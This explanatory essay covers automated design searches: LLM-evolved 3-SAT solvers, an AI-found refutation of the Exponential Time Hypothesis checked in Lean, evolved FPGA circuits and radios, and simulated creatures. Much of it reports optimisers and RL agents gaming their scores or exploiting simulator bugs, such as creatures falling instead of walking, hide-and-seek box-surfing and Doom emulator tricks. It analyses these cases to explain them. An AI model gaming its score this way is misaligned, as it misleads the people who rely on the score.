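A problem called 3-SAT links the evolved programs to the most surprising of the new proofs. You are given some on-off switches and a list of conditions, each about three switches, such as "switch 1 is on, or switch 4 is off, or switch 7 is on". You have to find out whether any setting of the switches meets every condition. Checking one setting is easy, but *n* switches have 2<sup>n</sup> settings. Many practical problems, including timetabling and checking circuits, can be rewritten in this form.

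Zhang, Sipling and Di Ventra (2026), in *Scientific discovery as meta-optimization*, had language models evolve programs that solve 3-SAT puzzles. They started from a solver that treats a puzzle's on/off switches as a physical system that settles into a solution, and they used puzzles built to have at least one solution. On puzzles with 1,810 switches, the winning design needed a median of about 125,000 steps, compared with 3.1 million for a carefully tuned version of the original. At 2,560 switches, the new design's median was 655,000 steps. The original hadn't solved half the puzzles after 25 million steps, so its median was more than 38 times as high.

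Solutions can be checked exactly, but it is less clear how to score a *solver*. It needs to handle large puzzles, which take too long to run on every candidate, and a solver that is fast at 100 switches may be useless at 1,000. Zhang and colleagues compared several scores, judging each by the largest puzzle size at which the resulting solver could solve more than half of 100 puzzles within a fixed budget. The starting solver reached 453 switches.

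| Score used by the search | New designs tried | Largest size solved |
|---|---|---|
| Experts' formula predicting the cost at 2,000 switches, first run | 166 | 2,560 |
| The same formula, second run | 166 | 640 |
| Weighted vote of many scores written by a language model | 166 | 1,280 |
| Share of puzzles solved at 320 switches | 62 | 453 |

The last run failed because its starting solver could already handle 320 switches, which left little to improve. Zhang and colleagues included it to show this. The difference between the first two rows is more striking because it is due only to chance. A single run, good or bad, is weak evidence about how well a search works. The weighted vote scored higher in an earlier run, at 1,810, but it didn't beat the experts' formula at its best.

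### The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

Zhang and colleagues made a solver faster on particular puzzles, while theorists ask how fast any solver could be. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which says that, for some number *c* above zero, every algorithm for 3-SAT takes at least 2<sup>cn</sup> steps on the hardest puzzles with *n* switches. Trying every setting corresponds to *c* = 1. If *c* were 0.1, this minimum would double with every ten extra switches. Refuting the hypothesis would require an algorithm for which the number of extra switches needed to double the time grows without limit.

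Anthropic and OpenAI both announced on 26 October that their AI models had found algorithms for 3-SAT that run in 2<sup>o(n)</sup> time, where *o(n)* means anything that grows more slowly than *n*. Anthropic's *A 2<sup>o(n)</sup> Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) states that an internal Claude research model found the core algorithm on 16 October "with 14M output tokens and no human input". That is about ten million words if it was ordinary English. Anthropic's researchers then worked with Claude to make the paper easier to read. The algorithm also solves the harder problem of counting how many settings work.

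By the standard used here, Claude found the algorithm on its own. People supplied the question and the training, which included a great deal of human mathematics. Anthropic's short statement on how the result came about doesn't quote the question, which matters a little, because anyone who asks for a fast algorithm is already guessing that one exists. The process was also less like breeding gaits or flipping pixels than the earlier searches were. A proof is either complete or incomplete, so the model had no gradually rising score to guide it and had to judge for itself which unfinished ideas were worth pursuing.

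The list of 92 references gives some indication of where those ideas came from. Three are works on the octonions, an eight-dimensional number system in which (*a* × *b*) × *c* needn't equal *a* × (*b* × *c*). Few people would look there for a way to set switches. Another is a 2024 paper by Andreas Björklund and Petteri Kaski, who had proved that a conjecture about multidimensional tables of numbers and a hardness conjecture related to ETH couldn't both be true. So specialists already knew that at least one conjecture they took seriously was false.

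### Why specialists expected the opposite

Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) reproduces a note, written two years earlier but never posted, on why people believed several conjectures that certain problems have no algorithm much faster than those already known. For 3SUM, the problem of finding three numbers in a list that add up to zero, the reasons are that many people had tried and failed to find a faster algorithm, and that the author thought there wasn't one. The author regrets that 3SUM lacks the stronger argument available for the P versus NP question, where one fast algorithm would give fast algorithms for an enormous range of other problems.

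ETH had a similar record. Researchers had improved 3-SAT algorithms for decades, and each improvement lowered *c*, but never to zero. By Anthropic's count, more than 800 papers assume ETH or a stronger version. Gasarch and two colleagues had just published a book on results of this type, and Fortnow calls the book "badly timed".

The failures were weaker evidence of impossibility than they seemed. Someone who believes that a fast algorithm is impossible has little reason to spend years looking for one, and much more reason to prove what follows if none exists. Many of those 800 papers did the latter. A failed computer search doesn't ruin anyone's career, so researchers can try one on questions that specialists consider closed. OpenAI could accept more than 3,300 failures in a single release.

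The refutation removes the support for many other results without showing that they are false. Fortnow gives examples in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026). If ETH had been true, no method of finding a group of *k* mutual friends in a large network could have been much better than trying every group of *k*. That may still be true, but ETH can no longer be used to show it. The new algorithm also doesn't help with the travelling salesman problem, because rewriting that problem as 3-SAT takes far too many switches.

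### An algorithm that nobody will run

The running time in both papers is 2<sup>O(n log log n / √log n)</sup>, which improves on trying everything only slowly as the number of switches *n* grows. If we ignore the constant hidden in the O, log log *n* / √log *n* takes the place of *c*, with logarithms to base 2. For 65,536 switches it is 4/4 = 1, so there is no gain. For 2<sup>256</sup> switches, about a thousandth of the number of atoms in the observable universe, it is 8/16, or a half. For 2<sup>65,536</sup> switches it is 1/16. The ratio still goes to zero as *n* grows, which is enough for the refutation.

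The actual algorithm needs even larger puzzles before it helps. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated from the parameters in OpenAI's paper that the faster of its two versions stops being an exhaustive search only at 2<sup>131,071</sup> switches and conditions. On any puzzle that fits in a computer, it tries every setting. Fortnow writes in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) that the refutation's algorithm will never beat CDCL, the method behind most practical solvers. CDCL tries settings, works out why they fail and avoids repeating the mistake.

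NASA's wire and Princeton's chips had to work as physical objects, but the theorem requires only that this algorithm exist. It holds even though the algorithm is useless on real puzzles. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) makes a similar point about the results OpenAI released earlier in October. Aaronson knew of no direct practical use for any of them, but expected mathematicians to find some if they came to understand the ideas in them.

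### What a proof checker leaves to people

Both companies wrote their proofs in Lean, a language in which a small program checks that each step follows from the ones before. The result doesn't depend on who wrote the proof or whether the author was guessing, so people can rely on the work of a system that can produce millions of words of fluent mathematics, far more than any referee could read.

However, Lean checks only the theorem written in the file, which may not match the one people care about, the theorem announced in the paper. A formal statement can fail to express what people meant, just as GenProg's tests accepted an empty list because they didn't quite express what people meant by sorting. Anthropic admits in notes quoted in Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026) that "no machine checks that this file says what the paper says".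 Anthropic used AI models to compare the two, and kept the file that states the theorem short so that people could read it.

Totó Busnello then read both companies' formal statements by hand. Szeider checked OpenAI's and found that it correctly stated the intended result. Its running time is slightly slower than the one in the paper but still refutes ETH. Both Lean proofs also counted steps on a theoretical machine, while the papers were about an ordinary computer. On 6 November Carlos Toledo reported that Claude agents had written machine-checked proofs connecting the two. These gaps were small compared with thermal noise in a detector, and people could find them by reading a few definitions carefully.

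Understanding the proof took longer than checking it, and some mathematicians regard understanding as the real goal. According to Novaknown, OpenAI's first version was so unreadable that a team spent ten days rewriting it. The website that hosts Anthropic's paper labels it "Human understanding: some parts". Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali posted simpler proofs within two days of the announcement, giving up some speed to make the argument easier to follow. A month later, Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass published an 18-page elementary proof. Cook (2026) reports in *An elementary refutation of ETH* that they used ChatGPT extensively to learn about the problem and try out constructions, but they say the main ideas behind their construction are their own.

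## Circuits evolved on real hardware

The searches for antennas, chips and physics experiments scored their candidates by calculation, and people built only a few of the winners. In the 1990s, researchers at the University of Sussex instead used a program that loaded each candidate circuit onto a real electronic device, ran it and measured the output. A candidate could therefore use any physical effect in the device, including effects that no simulator models. It could also come to depend on that particular device or on conditions in the room.

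### Two tones and no clock

Adrian Thompson's 1996 experiment used a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose circuit can be changed by writing new bits to its memory. The bits set which logical operation each of the chip's small, identical cells performs, such as AND or OR, and how the cell exchanges signals with its four neighbours. Thompson (1997) explains in *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* that no setting could damage this model, the Xilinx XC6216, so the evolutionary program could safely try anything. The program controlled a 10 by 10 block of cells in one corner of the chip through 1,800 bits, which allow 2<sup>1800</sup> settings, or about 10<sup>542</sup>.

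The circuit had to distinguish a tone of 1 kHz (1,000 cycles per second) from one of 10 kHz by holding its output at 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. This is easy with a clock, because a circuit can count the ticks during each cycle of the tone. Thompson allowed no clock and no components outside the chip. A cell reacts in under five nanoseconds, and one cycle of the slower tone lasts at least 200,000 times as long. Many people thought the task was impossible.

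To score a circuit, the equipment played it five half-second bursts of each tone in random order and measured its average output voltage during each burst. The score was the size of the difference between the averages for the two tones. A circuit that just copied its input to its output should have scored zero, because it would average about the same voltage for both. Small measurement effects raised such circuits' scores just enough that the search got stuck on them, so Thompson adjusted the formula to cancel those effects. An earlier scoring method had recorded only whether the output counted as a logical 0 or 1. It failed, probably because it couldn't register small improvements.

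Each generation had 50 circuits. The program copied the best one unchanged into the next generation and bred the other 49 from parents chosen by rank, with an average of 2.7 random bit changes in each. Testing a circuit took five seconds, so 5,000 generations took two to three weeks, while Thompson worked on another project.

The best circuit in the first generation produced a constant 5 volts whatever the input. By generation 220, the best circuit more or less copied its input. At generation 2,550, the output had waveforms that, in Thompson's words, "would seem utterly absurd to a digital designer". The cells are groups of transistors that amplify strongly, and engineers follow design rules so that the cells' outputs settle at 0 or 1. The score did not require the circuit to obey those rules internally. By generation 3,500, the output looked perfect on an oscilloscope, and the last occasional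 spikes had disappeared by about generation 4,100.

### The cells that led nowhere

To find out which cells the final circuit needed, Thompson had a program fix the output of one cell after another at 0 or 1, and keep each change that did no harm. The working circuit used only 32 cells. (Some popular accounts say 37.)

Some of the cells the circuit needed had no connected path to its output. Holding the output of one such cell in the top left corner constant caused only stray pulses or a slight delay. Another, at the bottom right, was essential even though its own output was not connected to anything. Two other signals passed through that cell. Thompson suspected that these cells affected their neighbours through the shared power supply or electromagnetic fields.

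Thompson thought it reasonable to claim that a human designer would have needed much more of the chip, but added that such claims are "always open to attack from genius designers". The comparison is also slightly artificial, since an engineer would normally add a clock.

### How the circuit measured time

Thompson and a colleague, Paul Layzell, later worked out most of how the circuit operated. It responded to how long its square-wave input stayed high in each cycle, which was 500 microseconds at 1 kHz and 50 at 10 kHz. But within about 20 nanoseconds of the input going high, the cells settled into fixed states and stayed there. When the input went low again, the correct output appeared within 200 nanoseconds. Something had therefore recorded how long the input was high while the whole circuit seemed inactive.

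The two researchers looked hard for hidden activity. Power consumption dropped to its resting level during the high part, and the internal signals they could monitor didn't change. They also built a detector on the chip for very short pulses, and it found none. A simulation of the circuit couldn't tell the tones apart, and neither could a version built from separate chips.

They then went back to the first ancestor that had responded to frequency. After each high part, it oscillated at one of two rates, depending on how long the high part had lasted. Its immediate predecessor had always oscillated at the slower rate, yet the two circuits had identical logic diagrams. The mutations had changed only details such as the source of an input that a cell didn't use.

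In the final circuit, one group of cells still began to oscillate differently after a long pulse than after a short one, and the other cells turned that difference into a steady output. This behavior depended on tiny delays in the connections between the cells. The unconnected cells were next to those connections or part of them, which explains why they mattered. No one yet knows what stored the length of the pulse. In *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (2002), Bird and Layzell suggest it was parasitic capacitance, the small amount of charge that wires and transistors hold even when the designer doesn't intend it.

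### Other temperatures and other chips

During the search the chip's temperature stayed within about five degrees of 31°C, and the circuit worked perfectly throughout that range. Thompson then heated the chip to 43°C with a 60-watt light bulb, and cooled it to 23.5°C by opening the laboratory windows on a breezy evening. In each case the circuit still worked, but its output for one of the two tones flickered briefly to the wrong value.

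When Thompson loaded the circuit into a different corner of the same chip, its score fell by about 7%. Another member of the final population scored within 0.1% of perfect there, and 100 more generations restored perfect performance. The original circuit also did worse on another chip of the same model.

Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter (2021), in *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware*, found that circuits evolved on newer chips depended much more on the individual chip and its temperature. They first designed a simple loop of cells by hand and loaded it onto four chips of the same model. Its frequency ranged from 9.37 to 9.91 million cycles per second, a spread of about 6%. Chips of the same model therefore differ even when a person has designed the circuit. They then evolved an oscillator on one chip and moved it to three others. Two produced no output, and the third produced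 a different frequency. On the original chip, heating to 62°C raised the frequency by several orders of magnitude until the output dropped to zero. After refrigeration at 7°C, the chip produced no output for several minutes, until it had warmed up.

This oscillator also performed poorly at room temperature. The score depended only on the number of pulses in one second, so the winning circuit scored well even though its pulses came at irregular intervals.

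### Attempts at robust versions

Thompson proposed testing each candidate on about ten chips from different batches, at different temperatures and supply voltages, and scoring it on all of them together. According to Whitley and colleagues, he later created a controlled environment for these tests, called the Evolvatron. NASA's antenna group later made random changes to its simulated wires for the same reason.

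A circuit that must work on ten chips can't rely on a quirk of one of them, so the search loses some of the effects that made the first circuit so small, though it can still use any effect that all ten chips share. In *Explorations in design space* (1999), Thompson, Layzell and Ricardo Zebulum presented a strategy for evolving robust circuits, but said only that useful and radically unconventional circuits were "in sight". Thompson and Layzell returned to the problem in *Evolution of Robustness in an Electronics Design* (2000). According to Silva and Floriano's summary in *Aplicação de algoritmos evolutivos em circuitos eletrônicos* (2009), part of the question was whether ignoring some rules of digital design could make circuits more robust as well as more efficient.

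By then Xilinx had discontinued the chip. Other manufacturers kept their configuration formats secret, so researchers no longer knew which bit controlled what. Whitley and colleagues blame this for the long gap in such experiments. They ran their own after hackers decoded the format of a cheap modern chip in 2015. Other researchers blame slow testing and the difficulty of evolving larger circuits. Slow testing is certainly a serious limit. In the five seconds Thompson needed to test one circuit, Princeton's emulator could score 5,000 chip layouts. Whitley and colleagues couldn't speed up testing by splitting it among several chips, because a circuit's score on one chip didn't hold on another.

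### The oscillator that was a radio

Layzell built a circuit board with a grid of electronic switches that let a program connect components in almost any arrangement. In one experiment, the goal was to produce a steady 25 kHz oscillation from ten transistors. Engineers normally set an oscillator's frequency with a capacitor, which stores charge and releases it through a resistor at a known rate. Large capacitors are hard to fit on a chip, so Layzell left them out.

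Transistors connected at random almost never oscillate. When Layzell rewarded only oscillation, the search had nothing to build on. Bird and Layzell give the score that replaced it:

score = *a* + *k* × (*f*<sub>min</sub> / *f*<sub>max</sub>) × (25,000 − |25,000 − *f*|)

Here *a* is the strength of the output, *f* is its average frequency and *k* is a constant. The equipment took 20 frequency readings over 2 milliseconds, and *f*<sub>min</sub> and *f*<sub>max</sub> are the lowest and highest readings. The ratio is 0.96 if the readings range from 24 to 25 kHz, but only 0.2 if they range from 5 to 25 kHz. The last term is largest when the average is 25 kHz. At 60 Hz or below, only the strength counted, so mains hum couldn't be counted as an oscillation.

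The formula rewarded any strong output, even noise, and gave a large bonus for a signal near the right frequency that stayed steady for 2 milliseconds, wherever the signal came from. Half of the 20 runs produced real oscillators within 1% of the target frequency. But Bird and Layzell found that some other high-scoring circuits had a weak output whose frequency fluctuated rapidly. These circuits were apparently amplifying radio waves from nearby computers, and the waves happened to be steady enough during the test.

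To do this, the circuits used the metal tracks of the circuit board, connected to an open switch, as an aerial. In many of the circuits that didn't oscillate, the output voltage rose when someone brought a hand near the board.

The radio is a weird but useless solution. It scored well as an oscillator without generating oscillations itself, and it would presumably have lost its signal if someone had switched off the computers.

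The real oscillators had odd dependencies too. Replacing the transistors with nominally identical ones changed the frequency by as much as 30%. Some circuits stopped when somebody unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby workbench. Reloading these circuits made them work with the iron on or off, but only if the program set the switches in their original order. In earlier experiments, circuits had worked only while the oscilloscope used to observe them was plugged in, because current flowed to ground through the oscilloscope. Once Bird and Layzell knew about this effect, they could reproduce it in a simulator by adding a resistor to represent the oscilloscope. When they simulated the later oscillators with all the stray capacitance they expected, the circuits didn't oscillate.

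### Why a simulator would have missed it

Bird and Layzell argue that it is practically impossible for a simulated search to develop a new kind of sensor. The programmer has to decide in advance which features of the surroundings can affect a candidate, and how. If the programmer doesn't expect radio waves to matter and leaves them out, no candidate can receive them.

They know of only one earlier device that developed a sensor in this way. In 1958 the British cyberneticist Gordon Pask demonstrated a dish of iron sulphate solution containing electrodes. Electric current made thin iron threads grow between the electrodes, and threads without current dissolved. Pask rewarded useful behaviour with more current, and in about half a day the threads grew into an "ear" that could distinguish a 50 Hz tone from a 100 Hz one. Nobody had to design a microphone, because vibration affected the threads'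 growth, as did magnetism and temperature.

The argument is strongest when it is about what people think to include in a simulator. NASA's antenna simulator calculated radio waves very accurately, and a circuit simulator could include them too, but few people would think to add the soldering iron on the next bench. Simulated searches for robot bodies have a similar limit. According to *Metasensor* (2024), research on evolving robot sensors often amounts to choosing and arranging sensors from a library the designer supplied.

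### Searching again on each device

A solution that works on only one device is poorly suited to mass production, because a manufacturer needs the same design to work on every copy. Such solutions can still be useful if the search is run separately on each device. Whitley and colleagues describe work by Eiichi Takahashi and colleagues on chips whose clock signal reached different parts at slightly different times. After the chips were made, an evolutionary algorithm adjusted the timing on the chips themselves to synchronize the parts.

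The same approach works with materials that nobody designed as circuits. *Evolution in Materio* describes a version of Thompson's experiment that used liquid crystal, the material in many flat screens, to tell 100 Hz from 5 kHz. Some attempts failed, but at least one succeeded. Researchers at the University of Twente evolved voltages that made a disordered network of gold nanoparticles act as any of 16 logic gates. A search took less than an hour and could work around defects in the material or even use them.

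Spacecraft electronics are another natural use, because a chip that behaves differently in extreme heat is hard to replace in space. At NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, Keymeulen, Zebulum and colleagues (2004) used an evolutionary algorithm to reconfigure a hot chip, and recovered its function at temperatures up to 280°C (*High Temperature Experiments for Circuit Self-Recovery*). The new settings might not suit the chip once it cooled, but the algorithm could then search again.

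## Simulated bodies, and designs that work only in the simulator

The circuits evolved at Sussex used physical effects that no simulator included. Conversely, a search inside a simulator can produce a design that relies on effects found only there. This is easy to see with simulated creatures, because anyone watching can tell whether a body is really walking.

### Falling instead of walking

In 1994 Karl Sims, a computer graphics researcher, bred virtual creatures made of jointed blocks. Each creature had a network of simulated nerve cells that moved its joints in response to their angles and the body's points of contact. Sims supplied the blocks, the types of joint and the physics, and the search produced the body and the network together. A typical population had 300 creatures, and the best fifth survived each generation.

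Sims scored walking by each creature's average speed along the ground during a lifetime of ten simulated seconds. He hoped for clever limbs or snake-like movements. Lehman and colleagues report that the search at first produced tall, rigid bodies that fell over, including some that somersaulted as they landed.

A rough calculation shows why this scored well. When a ten-metre column topples, its middle moves five metres sideways, an average of 0.5 metres per second over the ten-second trial. A creature that has only just begun to shuffle, at 0.2 metres per second, covers two metres in that time. If the column then turned end over end once more, it would travel another ten metres and average 1.5 metres per second, about walking pace. A column that only falls gains no more distance in a longer trial, so the shuffling creature would catch up after 25 seconds. Over a full minute, the column would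 average only 0.08 metres per second.

Falling was also easier for the search to find. A column that is 10% taller falls 10% farther, so the search could keep improving its score by changing a single number. Walking needs limbs of the right shape and joints that move in the right order, and a partly developed stride may not move the body forward at all.

Sims fixed this by letting each body collapse before measuring its movement. The simulator ran without friction or muscle force until the creature's centre of mass stopped sinking. Later runs produced creatures that crawled like inchworms, hopped, or rocked themselves forward by wagging a limb in the air.

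A corrected score can have a new loophole. Peter Krcah tried to evolve simulated creatures that could jump, and first scored them by the greatest height their centre of gravity reached. Most runs produced creatures about 15 centimetres tall that jumped about 7 centimetres, but some produced towers that stood still. Krcah then scored creatures by the greatest height reached by the block that had started lowest. Some of the next creatures were extremely tall and appeared to jump nearly ten times as high. Each was a long pole with a few large blocks at the top. It kicked its foot off the ground and toppled head first, which swung the foot high into the air.

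The fault was in the score. Towers and poles like these would fall over in the real world too, so a more accurate simulator would have made no difference.

### Movement that real physics forbids

Other creatures exploited errors in the simulated physics. A simulator calculates movement in small time steps, and Sims's first swimming experiments used the simplest method, the Euler method, which treats speeds and forces as constant during each step. The resulting error is larger for faster movement. For example, a weight bouncing on a frictionless spring should keep the same energy, but the Euler method adds about 4% per bounce if each bounce takes 1,000 steps, and about 48% for a faster bounce that takes only 100 steps.

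Some of Sims's swimmers got free energy in this way by twitching small body parts very quickly, and swam unrealistically fast. Creatures bred for jumping found a different bug, which threw them into the air when they knocked the corners of two of their own body parts together. Sims's *Evolved Virtual Creatures* links to a video of such outtakes.

Agents trained by reinforcement learning found a stranger flaw in a game of hide-and-seek. Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019), in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, put two teams in a simulated playground with walls, ramps and movable boxes. At each step, the hiders gained a point if the seekers could see none of them and lost a point otherwise, and the seekers scored the opposite. The seekers had to stay still for the first 40% of each game.

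After about 25 million games, the hiders were building forts out of boxes and locking them in place. After another 75 million, the seekers were using ramps to get over the walls. Ten million games later, the hiders had learned to drag the ramps to the edge of the playground and lock them there. Baker and colleagues thought this would be the last stage. But after 380 million games in total, the seekers were bringing a box to a locked ramp, climbing onto the box, and riding it to the fort.

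The ride worked because the simulator let players push themselves along even when they weren't touching the ground. If a player stood on a box and held it, the box moved too. A real person standing on a crate can't do this because they can push only against the crate. The hiders eventually responded by locking every box before building their fort.

The agents found other exploits. In an early version, the playground had no edges, and hiders picked up a wall and ran away behind it forever. In a later one, according to Dharna and colleagues, hiders got rid of ramps by pushing them into a corner at just the right angle to pass through the wall. OpenAI, where most of the team worked, admitted that it hadn't known its environment supported some of the strategies. Training reinforced both the forts and the box-riding because both won games, though only the forts would work in a real playground.

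### A learned copy of Doom

Ha and Schmidhuber (2018), in *World Models*, replaced the simulator with a learned copy. They recorded 10,000 games of random play in a level of the video game Doom where monsters shoot fireballs across a room, and trained neural networks to predict what would happen next. An evolutionary algorithm then trained a controller with only 1,088 adjustable numbers entirely inside this copy. The controller's score was the number of time steps it survived, up to 2,100, or about a minute.

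In early runs, the controller found ways of moving that stopped the emulator's monsters from firing, or that put out fireballs as they formed. Neither is possible in the real game. The emulator was learned from recordings of random play, so it was unreliable in situations that random play seldom reaches. The controller could raise its score by getting into those situations. It could also read the emulator's internal state, which a player of the real game never sees.

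Ha and Schmidhuber could adjust how random the copy of the game was. They trained a controller at each of several settings and then tested each one in the real game, where a player choosing actions at random survives for 210 steps on average.

| Randomness of the copy | Average score in the copy | Average score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
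| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

At the lowest randomness setting, the monsters in the copy never fired, whatever the controller did. Nearly every controller would have scored close to the maximum, so the search had almost nothing to select for, and the winner played the real game about as badly as random play. More randomness made tricks unreliable and forced the controller to dodge. The best controller beat the previous leading score of 820. Too much randomness made the copy so hard that the controller learned less.

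### Why a longer search finds more errors

At the speed Baker and colleagues report for the earlier stages, 380 million games of hide-and-seek would take about four days. A team that stopped after two days would have seen forts and ramps but no box-riding, and could have thought its simulator was sound.

Simple statistics explain why more searching uncovers more errors. A candidate's apparent score is its true quality plus the simulator's error about that candidate. Picking the highest score therefore favours overrated designs as well as good ones, as it can with the emulators for radio chips. If the errors follow a normal distribution (the bell curve), the largest of 100 errors averages about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the largest of a million about 4.9.

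The winner usually isn't the candidate with the very largest error, because its quality counts too. To work out how much of its advantage is real, suppose that quality and error are independent and both normally distributed, with a variance of 3 for quality and 1 for error. (The variance is the square of the standard deviation.) Quality then behaves exactly like the sum of three independent normal quantities, each with a variance of 1. So the apparent score is the sum of four such quantities, three belonging to quality and one to error. If all we know is that the total is eight points above average, we have no reason to credit one of the four more than another, and each contributes two points on average. Quality therefore accounts for six of the eight points, or three quarters. The same reasoning works for any two variances and gives

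real share of the advantage = variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of error)

When the two variances are equal, half of the winner's apparent advantage is real. The best of 100 random candidates then looks 3.5 standard deviations of quality better than average but is really 1.8 better. The best of a million looks 6.9 better and is really 3.4 better. The bigger search finds a better design, but the gap between its simulated and real quality also nearly doubles.

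In this model more searching never hurts, so it can't explain a search that ends up with something useless. But the gains from bugs aren't normally distributed, because most designs never trigger a bug and the few that do can gain a lot. Suppose one design in a million triggers a bug worth 20 standard deviations. A search that tries 100 random designs has a 1 in 10,000 chance of hitting the bug. With a million designs the chance is 63%, and with ten million it is almost certain. A design that triggers the bug will win regardless of its real quality, which is probably about average. The search through ten million designs would then usually deliver a worse design than the search through 100.

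Real searches can reach a bug much sooner than this, because they breed from the best performers. A swimmer that twitched slightly faster got slightly more free energy, so the search could approach the exploit gradually.

Evolutionary search can find some bugs with hardly any searching. In 1997 Robert Feldt evolved software to brake aircraft landing on a carrier, and got nearly perfect results almost at once. Feldt became suspicious because the problem should have been hard and the solutions had little in common. They turned out to apply a force too large for the computer to store, and the stored number sometimes rolled over to zero. The simulator scored zero force as a perfectly gentle landing.

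Proving that a search finds the highest possible score doesn't help with errors of this kind. In *Generative Evolutionary Design of Voxel-Based Soft Robots with Provable Optimality*, Song, Xiao and colleagues (2026) design soft robots in a two-dimensional simulator called Evolution Gym. Each robot is a grid of five by five cells, each either empty or filled with one of four materials, which allows up to 5<sup>25</sup> robots, about 3 × 10<sup>17</sup>. Song and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, their method converges on the highest-scoring robots, and suggest that this largely ensures reliability in the real world. But if the simulator overrates a few robots so badly that they get the highest scores, the method will converge on those.

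### LEGO bridges and frog cells

Some evolved designs have worked when people built them. In the late 1990s Pablo Funes and Jordan Pollack at Brandeis University evolved bridges, cranes and other structures out of simulated LEGO bricks. Their simulator was much simpler than Sims's and mainly checked whether the weight of the bricks would twist any joint hard enough to pull it apart. Funes and Pollack assembled the best designs from real bricks, and the structures held.

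The simulator was deliberately pessimistic about the strength of the joints. If a joint really fails at a load of 100, for instance, but its limit is set to 80 in the simulator, every structure that passes can carry at least a quarter more than the simulator requires. The search will still push the design to the limit, because a longer bridge scores better, but that limit will be the simulated 80 rather than the real 100.

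The structures looked so odd that the researchers Edmund Ronald and Moshe Sipper called them a case of "surprising surprise". They argued that people trust and use an engineered structure partly because it looks familiar, and these did not. In *Surprise in Design*, Funes replies that the program worked from the rules of physics rather than the rules of design, which are partly cultural, and that an aeroplane also looks incapable of flight at first. Both points seem right to me as far as they go, but a familiar look is useful evidence only because similar structures have stood for years in all kinds of weather. Loading a strange bridge with weights is better evidence that it can hold those weights, but doesn't show how it would handle other conditions.

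In 2020, Sam Kriegman and colleagues at the University of Vermont and Tufts University built evolved designs out of living tissue. They used skin cells, which are passive, and heart muscle cells, which contract on their own. Both came from embryos of the frog *Xenopus laevis*, so the results became known as xenobots. To find designs that could walk, the group ran an evolutionary algorithm 100 times from different random starting points, testing thousands of designs in simulation.

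The group considered more than a design's score when choosing what to build. Nobody could control exactly when each muscle cell would contract, so they added random variation to the timing and kept designs that still moved. They also dropped designs that would be too hard to make by hand. A microsurgeon then shaped a handful of the rest from frog tissue, each less than a millimetre across. The successful walkers moved much as the simulator had predicted, and failed when the researchers turned them upside down. This is good evidence that the evolved shape mattered, because a random lump of contracting muscle should move about as well either way up. But the group built only a handful of the thousands of designs, and picked ones that seemed likely to work, so we can't tell from this result how often evolved designs work in living tissue.

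### Narrowing the reality gap

The reality gap is the difference between a candidate's performance in the simulator and in the physical world. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2025) calls this difference the "performance gap" and uses "reality gap" only for the mismatch between the two environments. The distinction is useful because a robot can perform well despite a large mismatch if its behaviour doesn't depend on the parts of the simulation that are wrong.

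Simulated robots differ from real ones in many ways. Simulators usually treat a robot's limbs as perfectly rigid, but real limbs bend and vibrate. Real motors respond late, and a battery's voltage drops under load, which weakens the robot when it needs the most strength. Contact is especially hard to simulate, because real surfaces deform, stick and slip, while the simulator may treat a whole foot as a few points.

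One remedy is to measure the real robot and correct the simulator. Engineers can also slow the robot down, which makes it less sensitive to delays and modelling errors, or choose motors and sensors that are easy to simulate. Aljalbout and colleagues recommend testing the result on hardware, adjusting the simulator to match what happened, and training again. A second run in the same simulator will repeat the same error, so it can't replace the hardware test. A physical test can also mislead if it uses only one device. Thompson's circuit did worse on another chip of the same model.

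The most popular remedy is domain randomisation, which means training under many different simulator settings, such as different weights, frictions and delays. The NASA group did a narrower version of this when it scored each antenna several times with slightly different bends. The formula above shows that averaging over settings reduces only the errors that vary between them. Suppose that quality and error have equal variances, and that the program averages each candidate's score over ten settings. If the errors at different settings were independent, averaging would cut their variance to a tenth, and the real share of the winner's advantage would rise from 50% to 91%. If half of the error variance came from errors that are the same at every setting, the real share would rise only to 65%.

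The survey *Physical AI* (2026) likewise argues that a version that automatically widens the range of settings can prepare a robot only for changes in the settings people chose to vary. Baker and colleagues varied the walls, rooms and number of boxes from game to game, but the seekers still learned to ride boxes because the faulty rule about pushing was the same in every game.

Randomisation also has drawbacks. *Phys2Real* (2025) notes that robots trained this way often settle on an average behaviour that is safe for every object but not ideal for any of them. *Can Context Bridge the Reality Gap?* (2025) cites experiments in which varying the camera's position helped a robot work in the real world, but varying it too much made the robot fail more often. The Doom controller likewise did worse when Ha and Schmidhuber raised the randomness from 1.15 to 1.30.

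*How Should a Simulation-to-Reality Transfer Budget Be Spent?* (2026) compares randomising a simulator's settings with measuring them on the target system. Each trial on the target takes time, so the study varied how many trials went into measurement and how widely the settings ranged during training. A few trials closed most of the gap between the simulator and the target. Once there was any data from the target, training at the measured values worked significantly better than randomising around them. This result held across ten repeats, but the study used a system whose important properties a few trials could reveal. Measurement can't correct for an effect the simulator has no setting for, such as the charge that wires hold in an evolved circuit.

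These methods now work very well for some kinds of movement. Aljalbout and colleagues cite simulation-trained four-legged robots that cross difficult ground and drones that beat human champions at racing. However, people designed the robots and drones, so the search found only their behaviour.

Evolved bodies have recently left the laboratory too. In March 2026 Kriegman, now at Northwestern University, and colleagues described robots built from identical half-metre legs. Each leg has two sticks joined by a sphere that holds a motor, a battery and a computer, and it can turn about only one axis. People designed this module, and an evolutionary algorithm determined how several of them were joined into a body. *Agile legged locomotion in reconfigurable modular robots* (2025) describes how the group first compressed the huge number of possible arrangements into a smaller space that a program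 could search efficiently.

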